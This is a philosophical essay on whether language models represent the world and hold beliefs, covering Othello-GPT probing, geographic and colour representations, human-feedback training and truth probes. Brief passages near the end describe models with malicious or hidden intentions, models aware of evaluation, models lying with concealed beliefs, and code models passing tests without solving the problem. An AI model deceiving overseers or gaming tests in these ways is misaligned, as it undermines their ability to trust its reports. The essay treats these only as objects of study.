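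Yetman opposes the view that language models work like lookup tables, which list inputs with their outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12. Similarly, a table of Othello games with no C5 openings would be useless for a game that opens with C5, but the network did almost as well on games with that opening as on the others.

A more flexible table might match new inputs to similar ones. For example, a translation program that groups words by their letter pairs might put "kitty" with "kitten" and correctly translate "kitty" as *chaton*. Yetman replies that these groups are learned representations of features of the input. If so, they represent spelling, and a similar table for Othello might represent only patterns in lists of moves. The interventions are better evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, because they changed the predictions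 without changing the list of moves.

Yetman agrees that behaviour alone can't show whether the network represents the board. He imagines Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map, but she could also get there by trying every road or by following a rule such as "take every right turn". We have to look inside the network to rule out similar explanations of its moves.

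For evidence from a full-sized language model, Yetman cites research on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers at the company found a pattern of activations connected with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised it to ten times its original level, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. This is good evidence that the pattern has a causal role. Yetman takes no position on whether such states represent things in the world or only features of text.

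### One model of the game or many local rules?

According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research showed that the network first updates its record of the board and then uses that record to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, they could often recover the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may be able to use a shortcut at that stage, because the board is filling up and an empty square is more likely to be legal. Changing discs late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of only 0.112 errors, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

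Later researchers found signs that the network relies on many local rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes several of these studies. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) identified a neuron that becomes active after a certain kind of capture and updates the network's record of the captured discs. Singh and colleagues used decision trees to describe when each neuron is active, and found that neurons for the trapping rule are concentrated in the fifth and sixth layers.

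One such rule might be that C5 is a legal move if it is empty, D5 is "yours" and E5 is "mine". A person who knows Othello applies the same general rule to every line on the board, but the network may have learned many of these local rules separately. This counts against the idea that it has a single, unified model of the game, though it could still have a record of the board, since local rules need some record of who owns which disc.

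The championship network is further from having a unified model. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and others found that it may predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after a different opening that leads to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. It didn't respond consistently to the board itself, although a non-linear probe could recover more than 90% of the squares.

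Yetman can explain this fairly well, because he thinks robustness depends on the task and the conditions. The championship network is reliable on games like those it was trained on and unreliable on others, so the case for saying it represents the board is weaker than it is for the network trained on random games.

Other recent results give more support to the idea of an internal board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They report matching the models' states to the board with up to 99% accuracy, using an unsupervised method, and say that the models learned very similar features. This makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one network, but such a match doesn't show that the models use the features.

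Cao and colleagues studied illegal moves in the network trained on random games. Their probes could distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trapped nothing and moves that would have been legal for the other player. They also measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. Given a random legal move and a random illegal one, they could pick out the illegal move from these shifts alone about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They do not claim that the states they measured cause the network to follow the rules.

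### Who puts the disc on D4?

A defender of the stipulation claim could say, with some justification, that the researchers supplied the label "black disc on D4". The same lists of moves could describe a puzzle with 64 lamps that can be red, green or off, and that change according to the rules of Othello. Training on those lists could produce exactly the same network, and nothing in its activations would determine whether they were about discs or lamps. In the random games, there were also no actual discs for the network to be about, because a computer generated the games only as sequences of moves.

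But stipulation doesn't explain the results of the interventions. Researchers could decide that the vector for D4 stands for Madagascar, but this wouldn't help them predict what happens when they add it to the activations. To predict that, they need to know which square the vector corresponds to and which other squares are in line with that square. They discovered these facts, which don't depend on what they decide the vector stands for.

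In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant suggests something closer to the stipulation claim. He argues that a language model, considered as a scientific model, represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed. By analogy, Othello-GPT as a whole might represent the class of legal games that Li and colleagues chose. This could be true whatever we say about its activations, just as we can't learn how a machine works from economists' decisions about what it models.

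A structuralist can say that the activations pass both tests for an exploited correspondence. The later layers are sensitive to the activations, and the network's predictions are legal only if the activations match the actual board. The match is less obviously one of *structure*. Separate codes for 64 squares might be more like 64 of the toad's prey detectors than like a map. The structure may lie in the rules that connect the codes. If a neuron responds to D5 and E5 together when C5 is a possible move, its connections reflect that the three squares are in a line. As with place cells, one could test this by altering the connections but not the code for each square. If the structure is there, the network should then predict moves that would be legal on a board with a different layout.

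Egan could accept all these results. On her view, the activations are real vehicles, and the theory of the network describes a function from 64 values to a set of legal moves. "Black disc on D4" is a gloss that connects this function with the game we wanted to understand. The lamp example supports her, since we could give the same network a different gloss.

### Could an experiment decide between Egan and the structuralist?

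Nanda and colleagues discovered that "mine" fits the network's code much better than "black", whatever a scientist wants to explain. This might seem to count against Egan, because the words look like two descriptions of the same disc, and her view might lead us to expect the choice between them to depend on the scientist's interests. Egan can reply that the discovery is about which values the activations stand in for when the network computes its function, and so belongs to the computational theory rather than to the gloss.

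A realist could also appeal to training. Each time the network gave too low a probability to the actual next move, training adjusted its connections, so the board code presumably exists because it helped with prediction. On Shea's theory, learning from feedback like this can give a system functions, and a wrongly coded disc would then be an error by a standard that nobody has to stipulate. Harding avoids the issue by choosing the task herself. Egan could reply, as in the toad's case, that calling a state "false" is part of the gloss.

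It is therefore hard to see how any experiment on the network could decide between the two views. Egan and the structuralist can agree about which activations match which squares and how training produced them, and they would expect the same results from any intervention on those activations. They disagree about whether these facts *make* an activation represent something.

Experiments could still show whether a purely mathematical explanation leaves out anything that helps us predict what a system does, but Othello is a poor test. A board position is already a mathematical object, an assignment of one of three values to each of 64 squares, so the gloss adds very little to Egan's mathematical description apart from the words "disc" and "black". In vision, by contrast, the mathematical description can be correct when the gloss is wrong, as when a shadow sets off the edge detector.

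Othello is also unusual because the list of moves and the rules together determine exactly one position. A complete list of moves can't be wrong about the game it specifies in the way a weather report can be wrong about the weather. The experiments are clean because researchers can work out the correct state of every square and the legal moves on any altered board. Most text doesn't determine the state of the world so exactly, because people leave things out, make mistakes and invent things. A network could therefore in principle be very good at predicting what people write without having any states that are about the world they write about.

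## Capital cities and colours in models trained on text

Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and it gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers itself. Its replies are much like those the other speaker would have sent, even when the messages mention coconuts, which it has never encountered.

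Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published this thought experiment in 2020. As Williams recounts, they expect readers to agree that the octopus doesn't understand its own messages about coconuts, and they think the same is true of language models that learn only from text. Williams calls such models *text-bound*, because their inputs, outputs and training data are all text.

The octopus does have an indirect link to coconuts, because some of its states correlate with the signal for "coconut", and people presumably send that signal more often when coconuts are around. Williams thinks this link is too loose to help much, because people often talk about things that are absent, past or fictional. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call the general difficulty the *vector grounding problem*. A language model turns words into vectors, and the problem is to say what, if anything, connects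 those vectors with things outside text. A word's history may explain how it refers to something, but this problem concerns the model's internal states.

One possible answer is structural. The relations among the octopus's states might come to match the relations among the things people send messages about, just as the relations among a rat's place cells match the relations among places.

### Three early studies

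Language models seem to give similar vectors to words for similar colours. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models already trained on text. It compared their vectors for 18 common English colour terms with the colours themselves. Each term's colour was the average of the samples given that name in an earlier survey, in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. The paper measured colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look.

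The 18 terms form 153 pairs. Abdou and colleagues checked whether the pairs with more similar vectors also name colours that look more alike. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. When the terms appeared in simple sentences of the form "the skirt is violet", BERT's best layer scored 0.24, meaning the rankings agreed in about 62% of comparisons. A much simpler method, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, scored 0.23. The language models did somewhat better than the simple methods in a second test, which used a linear map from vectors to colours. Terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space less well.

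In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of places and dates in models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. They trained only probes, since the models had already finished their ordinary training, though Williams describes them as training language models on texts about places and events.

Gurnee and Tegmark gave the models 39,585 place names, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded the activations at the end of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations, and tested the probes on names left out of the training. They measured success by R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. In the largest Llama-2 model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, but only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of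 which are obscure. For probes that predicted the years in which historical figures died, it was 0.84.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could do well even if the model represented only which country each place is in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates in training and then put every place in the middle of its country. To check this, they trained probes without any places from a given country and tested them on that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For the largest model, this error rose from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned some geography.

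They also found individual neurons that respond to time or place. In one experiment, they gave a smaller Llama-2 model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19". Fixing the activity of one time neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted.

The study of capital cities tells us more about how a model uses its vectors. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, concentrated on GPT2-Medium, a small model by current standards. Each of its layers adds vectors to a running total, and one can convert this total into the word that the model would produce if it stopped there. When the model had to name the capital of Poland, the total corresponded to "Poland" up to the eighteenth layer. The nineteenth layer then added a vector, **o**, and the total corresponded to "Warsaw":

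**x**(Poland) + **o** = **x**(Warsaw).

Merullo and colleagues tested whether **o** would turn other countries into their capitals. They gave the model a meaningless pattern, "table mug free China", repeated so that the next word should be "China". Then they replaced part of the output of the last few layers with **o**. "Beijing" became the model's top prediction, although the text had not mentioned capitals.

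The vector did not work equally well for every country. Across 248 countries and territories, it raised the correct capital on average from about tenth to third place in the model's ranking of possible next words. The capital reached first place in only 21.3% of cases, and the vector had no real effect in about 37%. Sometimes it led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had never firmly learned the capitals of countries that people rarely write about. The effect was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. They found the mechanism only for relations that pair each item with exactly one other.

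Later work suggests one reason such arithmetic can be unreliable. A model's vector for "boat" has to record that the word is lower-case and rhymes with "coat", as well as that boats float. According to *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), much of a model's internal state has nothing to do with meaning, and this kind of arithmetic works only in the part that concerns meaning.

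### A map of the world or of word use?

People write about places in the same region in similar ways, so a model could learn a good deal of geography from which words occur together. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much can be learned this way by repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with *static* vectors, a simple kind that stays the same in every context. He also used static vectors for Wikipedia articles. Each of these belongs to one particular place, so places that share a name have separate vectors.

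The results below are for 5,984 places that weren't in the probes' training data. The last column shows how well each method's predicted latitudes matched the order of places within the same country, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Latitude within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Static article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
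| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

Even the word vectors account for about half the variation in places' coordinates. Barenholtz found that eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western places are closer to the names of American universities. Southern places are closer to words like "dengue". A probe can combine many small hints like these, though no single word gives a location.

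A high R² also requires very little geographical detail. A method that used only each place's country, and always predicted the average position of places in that country, would reach about 0.96, which is higher than the score for either language model. Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about countries was therefore serious. When Barenholtz left out whole continents in turn, all the methods predicted the missing coordinates less accurately than guessing their average would have.

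But the language models still have some advantage. The article vectors match Pythia on R², as Barenholtz says, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. He also removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a place's country could predict, and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe ordered places within countries better than the original one, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the model seems to have some finer geographical information that the static vectors lack, though it may have got this from subtler patterns of word use. Barenholtz concludes only that successful probes can't show that language models have a model of the world, not that they don't have one.

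Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how word use can produce these patterns. A simple word model learns a vector **w** for each word, such that for any two words i and j,

**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. The right-hand side is positive if they occur together more often than chance, and negative if less often. We get the product on the left by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results.

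Suppose this score is 1 for a season's name with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite seasons. The vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter have exactly these products. They also lie on a circle in the order of the year, although we put in only facts about how often words occur together. Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this for evenly spaced points on a cycle, such as the months. The only condition is that how often two words occur together depends solely on the distance between the things they name. Under the same condition, years form a curve and places form a curved sheet, and linear probes can recover dates and coordinates from them. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for such shapes in Llama-2-7B and reports curved arrangements for the release dates of songs, books and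 films and for places in the United States.

An experiment by Karkada and colleagues makes it harder to treat word use and the world as simply competing accounts of what a model represents. They deleted all the information about how often months occur near other months, and the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. Their explanation is that the use of many words depends on the season. People write "ski" more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August". They therefore treat the time of year as a hidden variable that affects the whole vocabulary. If they are right, word use has this circular structure because the year does, so the model's match with the seasons is a by-product of its match with text, but not a coincidence.

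### Which match explains the model's success?

Nearly everyone in this debate can agree that the models' vectors match both the world and word use to some degree. On a structural theory, the model represents whichever structure it exploits. Williams therefore tests whether the system's processing is sensitive to the relations among its states and whether its success depends on how good the match is. These are the same two tests that distinguished a rat's map from an accidental match.

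Merullo and colleagues' results bear on the first test. Williams suggests that a model might compute the step from "France" to "Paris" and then take the same step from "Poland", but admits that this goes beyond those results. If a model does this, the relation between two vectors would affect its output.

The second test is harder to apply, because we have to say what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, that few people hear about it, and that nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. This is a failure if its task is to name the capital, but a success if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

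Ordinary *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in existing text, supports the second description. Suppose that 90% of relevant sentences continue with "Warsaw" and 10% with "Kraków", and that the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of p and "Kraków" the rest. A standard measure of its average error is

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p).

This is smallest when p = 0.9. The actual capital doesn't appear in the formula, so training would push the model towards the same answer whichever city was Poland's capital.

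A model with only this training may still have states that match the real capitals, because it might use facts about the world to predict words. For example, to continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, it might first work out the correct capital and then choose a plausible mistake. It might instead predict the next word directly from patterns in earlier text. Both mechanisms would produce the same text, so we can't tell from the task alone which one the model uses.

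Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on the real capitals as an intermediate step in making predictions. Patterns of word use don't always match the real capitals, since people may well mention Sydney more often than Canberra when they write about Australia. Experimenters could alter the model's vectors to fit the real capitals better, and separately alter them to fit word use better. If the model relies on the real capitals, the first change should improve its predictions more than the second.

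Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, did part of this with two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. As Williams describes the experiment, they used probes to find how the models' activations varied with latitude and longitude. For a city such as Tokyo, they then pushed the activations towards or away from the values matching its true location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly.

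Williams has two reservations about this result. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as successful if it was true, but these models had only been pre-trained, so he thinks the standard should have been how probable the answer was. They also didn't test whether disturbing the match with word use would have done just as much damage. The first problem seems less serious, because true answers and probable answers are usually the same for questions about well-known cities. The second remains, since Barenholtz's study doesn't provide that test. He compares what probes can recover and doesn't change what the models do.

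### Does human feedback reward the truth?

After pre-training, developers often train a model further on human judgements. People say which of two answers they prefer, and a second network learns to predict these preferences. Its predictions serve as rewards for the language model. Developers may ask the people comparing answers to prefer helpful, honest and harmless ones, so a false answer can lose because it is false. Williams concludes that such training can give a model the task of producing true answers, as feedback and other stabilising processes give animals' behaviour its functions.

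Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about the two kinds of training. They agree with Williams that a structural match isn't enough for representation, but they discuss structure only briefly. According to Williams, earlier philosophical work on language models, including theirs, has mostly relied on informational links between a model's states and the world. The informational and structural approaches face the same difficulty with pre-training. A model's state may carry information about Warsaw or match the layout of Polish cities, but if success for the model means predicting words, we still need a reason to say that the state represents the city rather than the word.

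One can object that human feedback rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not they are true. In Williams's story, few people have heard about the move to Kraków. If the raters haven't heard about it either, they will prefer "Warsaw", and the further training will reward the same mistake that pre-training did. A defender of Williams can reply that raters usually approve of "Warsaw" because Warsaw is the capital, so the facts about Poland help to explain what the training rewards. But those facts also help to explain what pre-training rewards, because people usually write "Warsaw" for the same reason.

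Human feedback still differs from pre-training, but the difference depends on what the raters do. If they check answers in an up-to-date source, they will prefer the correct answer even where most written text is wrong, and pre-training has no equivalent check. If they go by what they remember, human feedback is much closer to pre-training than Williams suggests. So we need to know how raters judged a particular kind of answer before we can say that training made truth the standard for it.

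Relying on training to determine what a state represents raises a different problem. Suppose that a model has learned to predict words, and that its vectors for capitals match word use and the real capitals equally well. In a further round of training, human raters check a few of its answers about capitals, find them all correct and reward them, which leaves the vectors almost unchanged. On an account like Williams's, the standard of success may now be truth, so the vectors could come to represent cities when they had previously represented words. It seems odd that a state's content could change when neither its structure nor its effects have changed.

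Someone who believes function depends on history can accept this, as she accepts the similar result about the swamp toad. But then we learn more from a vector's content about how the model came to work as it does than about what it will do next. If someone accidentally copied the model's final settings into a new machine, the new machine would write the same sentences about Poland.

### Images, tools and code that runs

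Many current models take images as well as text, call on tools such as search engines, and train on tasks whose results a computer can check. These models aren't text-bound, and Williams mentions such systems only to set them aside. One of his examples is SayCan, a robot that uses a language model. If someone says they have spilled a drink, it can break the request into steps, find a sponge and bring it to the spill. Its success depends on where the sponge is, so the octopus argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to it.

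Images make a smaller difference. If a model trained only on text writes that a certain tomato is red, there may be no actual tomato that it could be wrong about. A model given a photograph of a green tomato can misdescribe that tomato's colour, so its states have a target that doesn't come only from how people use words. But if the model is trained to predict captions, its success is still measured against what people write, and people may caption green tomatoes carelessly. Abdou and colleagues also ran their colour tests on two early models that had learned from images or video as well as text, and found no major differences. This result was preliminary and may not hold for newer models.

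In the Kraków case, a model with a search engine could find a recent news report and answer "Kraków", even if its own vectors still led from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The whole system would then respond to the change in Poland. If we say that the system has information about the new capital, it still doesn't follow that the vectors Merullo and colleagues studied contain it.

Training on checked outcomes can reward an answer that hardly anyone would write and no rater would have preferred. Suppose programmers often make the same mistake in a certain function. Pre-training rewards a model for reproducing the mistake, and a rater may not notice it. If the developers run the code and reward the model only when the code passes a set of tests, the mistake will count against the model. On a theory like Shea's, this gives the model a task whose success depends on what the program does.

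Such training has limits like those of human feedback. A model might learn to write code that produces the answers the tests require without solving the general problem. Training would then have stabilised passing the tests, not writing a correct program. Success at programming also wouldn't show that the model's vectors for capitals are about cities. If the checker for geography questions compared the model's answers with an old list of capitals, it would keep rewarding "Warsaw" after the move. A checked outcome supports content about the world only where the check depends on the relevant part of the world.

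### The city or the word?

A user who reads "Warsaw" on her screen takes it to mean the city, just as she did with "Madagascar". But she never sees the model's internal states and hasn't given them any meaning.

Egan's view of brain states suggests how a deflationist might deal with these. The theory of how the model finds capitals describes the model adding one vector to another, and "Warsaw" is a gloss on the result. To explain why the model predicts text so well, we would naturally say that the resulting vector represents the word. To explain why a tourist who relies on the model arrives in the right city, it is more natural to say that the vector represents the city. On this view, no further fact makes one description correct and the other wrong.

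This seems right for the many cases in which the two structures agree. When they differ, our interests alone don't determine which gloss to prefer. Suppose Williams's experiment showed that a model's predictions improve when its vectors fit word use better, and get worse when they fit the real capitals better. A scientist who still said that the vectors represent cities would expect the model to do well on Australia in just the cases where it was likely to write "Sydney". Egan could accept this result, because she thinks a useful gloss has to fit the real relations between a system and its surroundings. But she would also have to accept that an experiment gave us a reason to prefer one gloss, whatever we wanted to explain about tourists.

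We would therefore learn more from this experiment than we could from the Othello experiments, because the world and the text differ in ways that experimenters can exploit. A deflationist could still deny that the better explanation reveals a special relation of representing, just as she does for the toad and the rat.

Different states of the same model may also represent different things, some of them words and others cities. Merullo and colleagues identified the vector for "Warsaw" by converting the model's running total into the word it was about to produce. Near the end of its processing the model has to select a word, so there is a strong case that states at that stage are about words. Gurnee and Tegmark, using probes, found that information about location builds up during the first half of the layers and then levels off. If an earlier state puts Warsaw east of Berlin and affects what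 the model writes about journeys between them, there would be a better case that it is about the city. Yetman makes a useful comparison with a printed map, which carries information about the ink that the factory had but doesn't represent the ink, because the traveller who uses the map isn't doing anything that concerns ink. Likewise, to decide whether one of the model's states represents a word or a city, we have to find out what the model uses that state to do.

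## AI agents said to believe and want things

In July 2026 Anthropic published a study of the internal workings of its Claude language models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Gurnee and colleagues examined a model disposed to write malicious code and found patterns in its activations for the words "secretly" and "trick". They describe these patterns as signs of the model's intentions, and they also describe models as aware that someone is evaluating them.

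Developers often say that AI agents, which are language models connected to tools to carry out tasks with many steps, believe and want things. Suppose an agent tidying someone's computer deletes a folder, and the developer reports that the agent believed the folder was a duplicate and wanted to free some space. The developer is attributing two states to the agent, each with a content, and using them together to explain the deletion. Having a content isn't enough to make a state a belief, since a wish or a guess can have the same content. So more has to be the case for this report to be true than for "this vector represents a black disc on D4" to be true.

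### Predicting an agent by treating it as rational

Daniel Dennett's answer starts from a method of prediction he calls the *intentional stance*. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. For example, someone playing against a chess computer assumes that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. She doesn't trace its electrical currents or read its program. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

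Views like this are forms of *interpretationism*. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. People meet this condition, unlike apples.

Lederman and Mahowald apply the definition to cases in which a language model uses a new name for a new thing. A chatbot might inherit the reference of "Madagascar" from people who used the name before, but a new name has no previous users. The easiest explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to that thing. For an interpretationist, this is direct evidence that the model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism doesn't require consciousness, so this conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds.

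A clock is easy to predict too, but we don't have to treat it as rational to predict it. Wilder adds in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that we can make any behaviour look rational by inventing strange enough beliefs and desires. For example, we could say the agent deleted the folder because it wanted to annoy its user and believed she loved duplicates. To exclude such explanations, we need a standard for what a rational agent would believe given its information.

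Wilder and his student Khurram Yamin use such a standard to test language models on simple decisions. One of their conditions is that a belief should summarise everything the agent knows about the matter. Once we hold the belief fixed, the truth should make no further difference to the action:

P(action | belief, truth) = P(action | belief).

For example, suppose an agent states the probability that each folder is a duplicate, then decides whether to delete it. If it deletes 90% of the real duplicates among the folders it rates at 70%, but only 20% of the others it rates at 70%, it must be using information that its stated probability leaves out, so the stated probability isn't its whole belief. Wilder reports that language models, especially strong ones, come close to meeting such conditions, and he thinks it is useful to say they have beliefs, at least in tasks like these.

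He also asks what has the beliefs. The same model may delete the folder under one set of instructions and keep it under another, for inconsistent reasons. We could attribute the belief to the model, to the model with its instructions, or to the model in a particular conversation. "It believed the folder was a duplicate" may be a good explanation of what happened in one conversation even if it describes the model badly.

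Interpretationism has the advantage that the developer's report can be tested without looking inside the agent. Many philosophers think this is also why the view is wrong. An impossibly large table that listed a sensible action for every situation could behave just like a rational agent, and an interpretationist would have to say that it has beliefs.

### Belief reports and temperature readings

Egan's account of belief is deflationary in a different way. She treats everyday reports of what people believe as glosses too, and compares them with temperature readings. We use the number in a reading to pick out a physical state of the air, as we used the number seven to pick out a stone's mass. Likewise, we can use the proposition that the folder is a duplicate to pick out one of the agent's possible states, without supposing that a special relation connects the two.

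The comparison with temperature explains how a belief report can be informative and even true on a deflationary view. It doesn't show that the content of a belief depends on our purposes, though, because much about temperature doesn't depend on them. We can choose whether to report a room's temperature as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. But if the room warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius and then to 30, the two increases are equal on both scales, since the Fahrenheit readings are 50, 68 and 86. Physicists are realists about whatever all the acceptable scales have in common.

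A realist about belief can say the same. Suppose one report says that the agent believed the folder was a duplicate, and another that it believed only that a log file listed the folder as one. If the log is wrong and the agent has compared the folders itself, the first report leads us to expect that it will keep the folder, and the second that it may delete it. An experimenter could test which is right, so the reports aren't two scales for measuring a single state. Egan could accept the result, but then, as with the capital cities, the choice between reports depends less on our purposes than the word "gloss" suggests. Her case is stronger where two reports would lead us to expect the same behaviour in every situation we could arrange.

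### Can a probe read a belief?

On a more demanding view, the agent believes that the folder is a duplicate only if it has an inner state with that content and the state does what beliefs do. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require both inner representations and dispositions to act. They assess language models against informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation, and think the models do fairly well. They find the evidence about dispositions to act less decisive.

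If beliefs are inner states, a probe might be able to read them, as probes read the board from Othello-GPT. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two ways of reading them in LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. The first, which follows Azaria and Mitchell, trains a probe on the model's activations near the end of statements labelled true or false, such as that Tripoli is a city in Libya. Levinstein and Herrmann then tried the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

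| Training and test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on other topics, tested on ordinary statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Trained on other topics, tested on negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Also trained on the ordinary versions and on negations from the other topic, tested on negated statements | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover probes on three late layers, and guessing would give about 50%. A probe unaffected by the word "doesn't" would misclassify a negated fact whenever it classified the original correctly, so it would score about 18%. The actual probes did better than this but still worse than guessing. They had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones.

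The second method, by Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If p is the probe's output for the statement and q its output for the negation, the training minimises

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is small if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. But suppose a probe gives 0.99 to every ordinary statement and 0.01 to every negated one. Its error is only 0 + 0.01², or 0.0001, even though its outputs don't depend on whether the statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann found roughly this pattern. On the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for ordinary statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and accuracy across the layers was between 50% and 57%.

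Better training might fix these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann think there is also a problem in principle. A probe could detect whether a statement is true *and commonly believed*. The probabilities that a statement has and lacks this property also add up to 1, so a consistency check can't distinguish it from truth. Labels help only where people already agree about the answers, which is exactly where truth and common belief coincide.

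Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and rely entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what the uncle believes, because he buys shares based on his own bad predictions. So we need to know whether the model uses what the probe finds. This is Harding's second criterion, applied to truth instead of the owner of a disc. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) proposes conditions that a representation must meet to count as belief-like.

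None of this shows that language models lack beliefs. Some critics argue that a model can't have any because it only predicts the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system may have to keep track of the truth to do something else well, and that whether language models do so is largely an empirical question.

The problem persists in models newer than LLaMA 30b. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four lie detectors, two of which were probes. Across 31 open models prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also used 13 *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a trait they want to study. These had hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and Cooney checked the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. The probes did much worse on them. A detector that judged the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy (the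 average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that show up in written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### From words to attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) proposes the much more ambitious project of reading *propositional attitudes* off a network. Each consists of an attitude, such as believing, wanting or supposing, and the proposition it is directed at. His long-term goal is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. A log for the tidying agent might show that it first supposed the folder was a duplicate, then came to believe it, and then intended to delete the folder.

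Chalmers explains why a list of active concepts wouldn't be enough to show what a system believes or wants. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. And if a system represents an earthquake, it matters whether it believes the earthquake has happened or has the earthquake as a goal.

Chalmers takes the project from two philosophers of the 1970s. David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means if we knew every physical fact about him. Donald Davidson set a similar problem but let the interpreter use only behaviour. Researchers who study language models are closer to the situation Lewis imagined than anyone who studies people, because they can record every activation. But Chalmers notes that a network's activations would contain only its current thoughts,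 while its standing beliefs would be in its weights, the values set by training.

The study by Gurnee and colleagues gives the best idea so far of how much of this researchers can do. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, looks for activations that make a model ready to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they measured how small changes to the activations there affect the final layer's activations, and averaged the results over a thousand texts to get a matrix J. For an activation vector h, the lens gives

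softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

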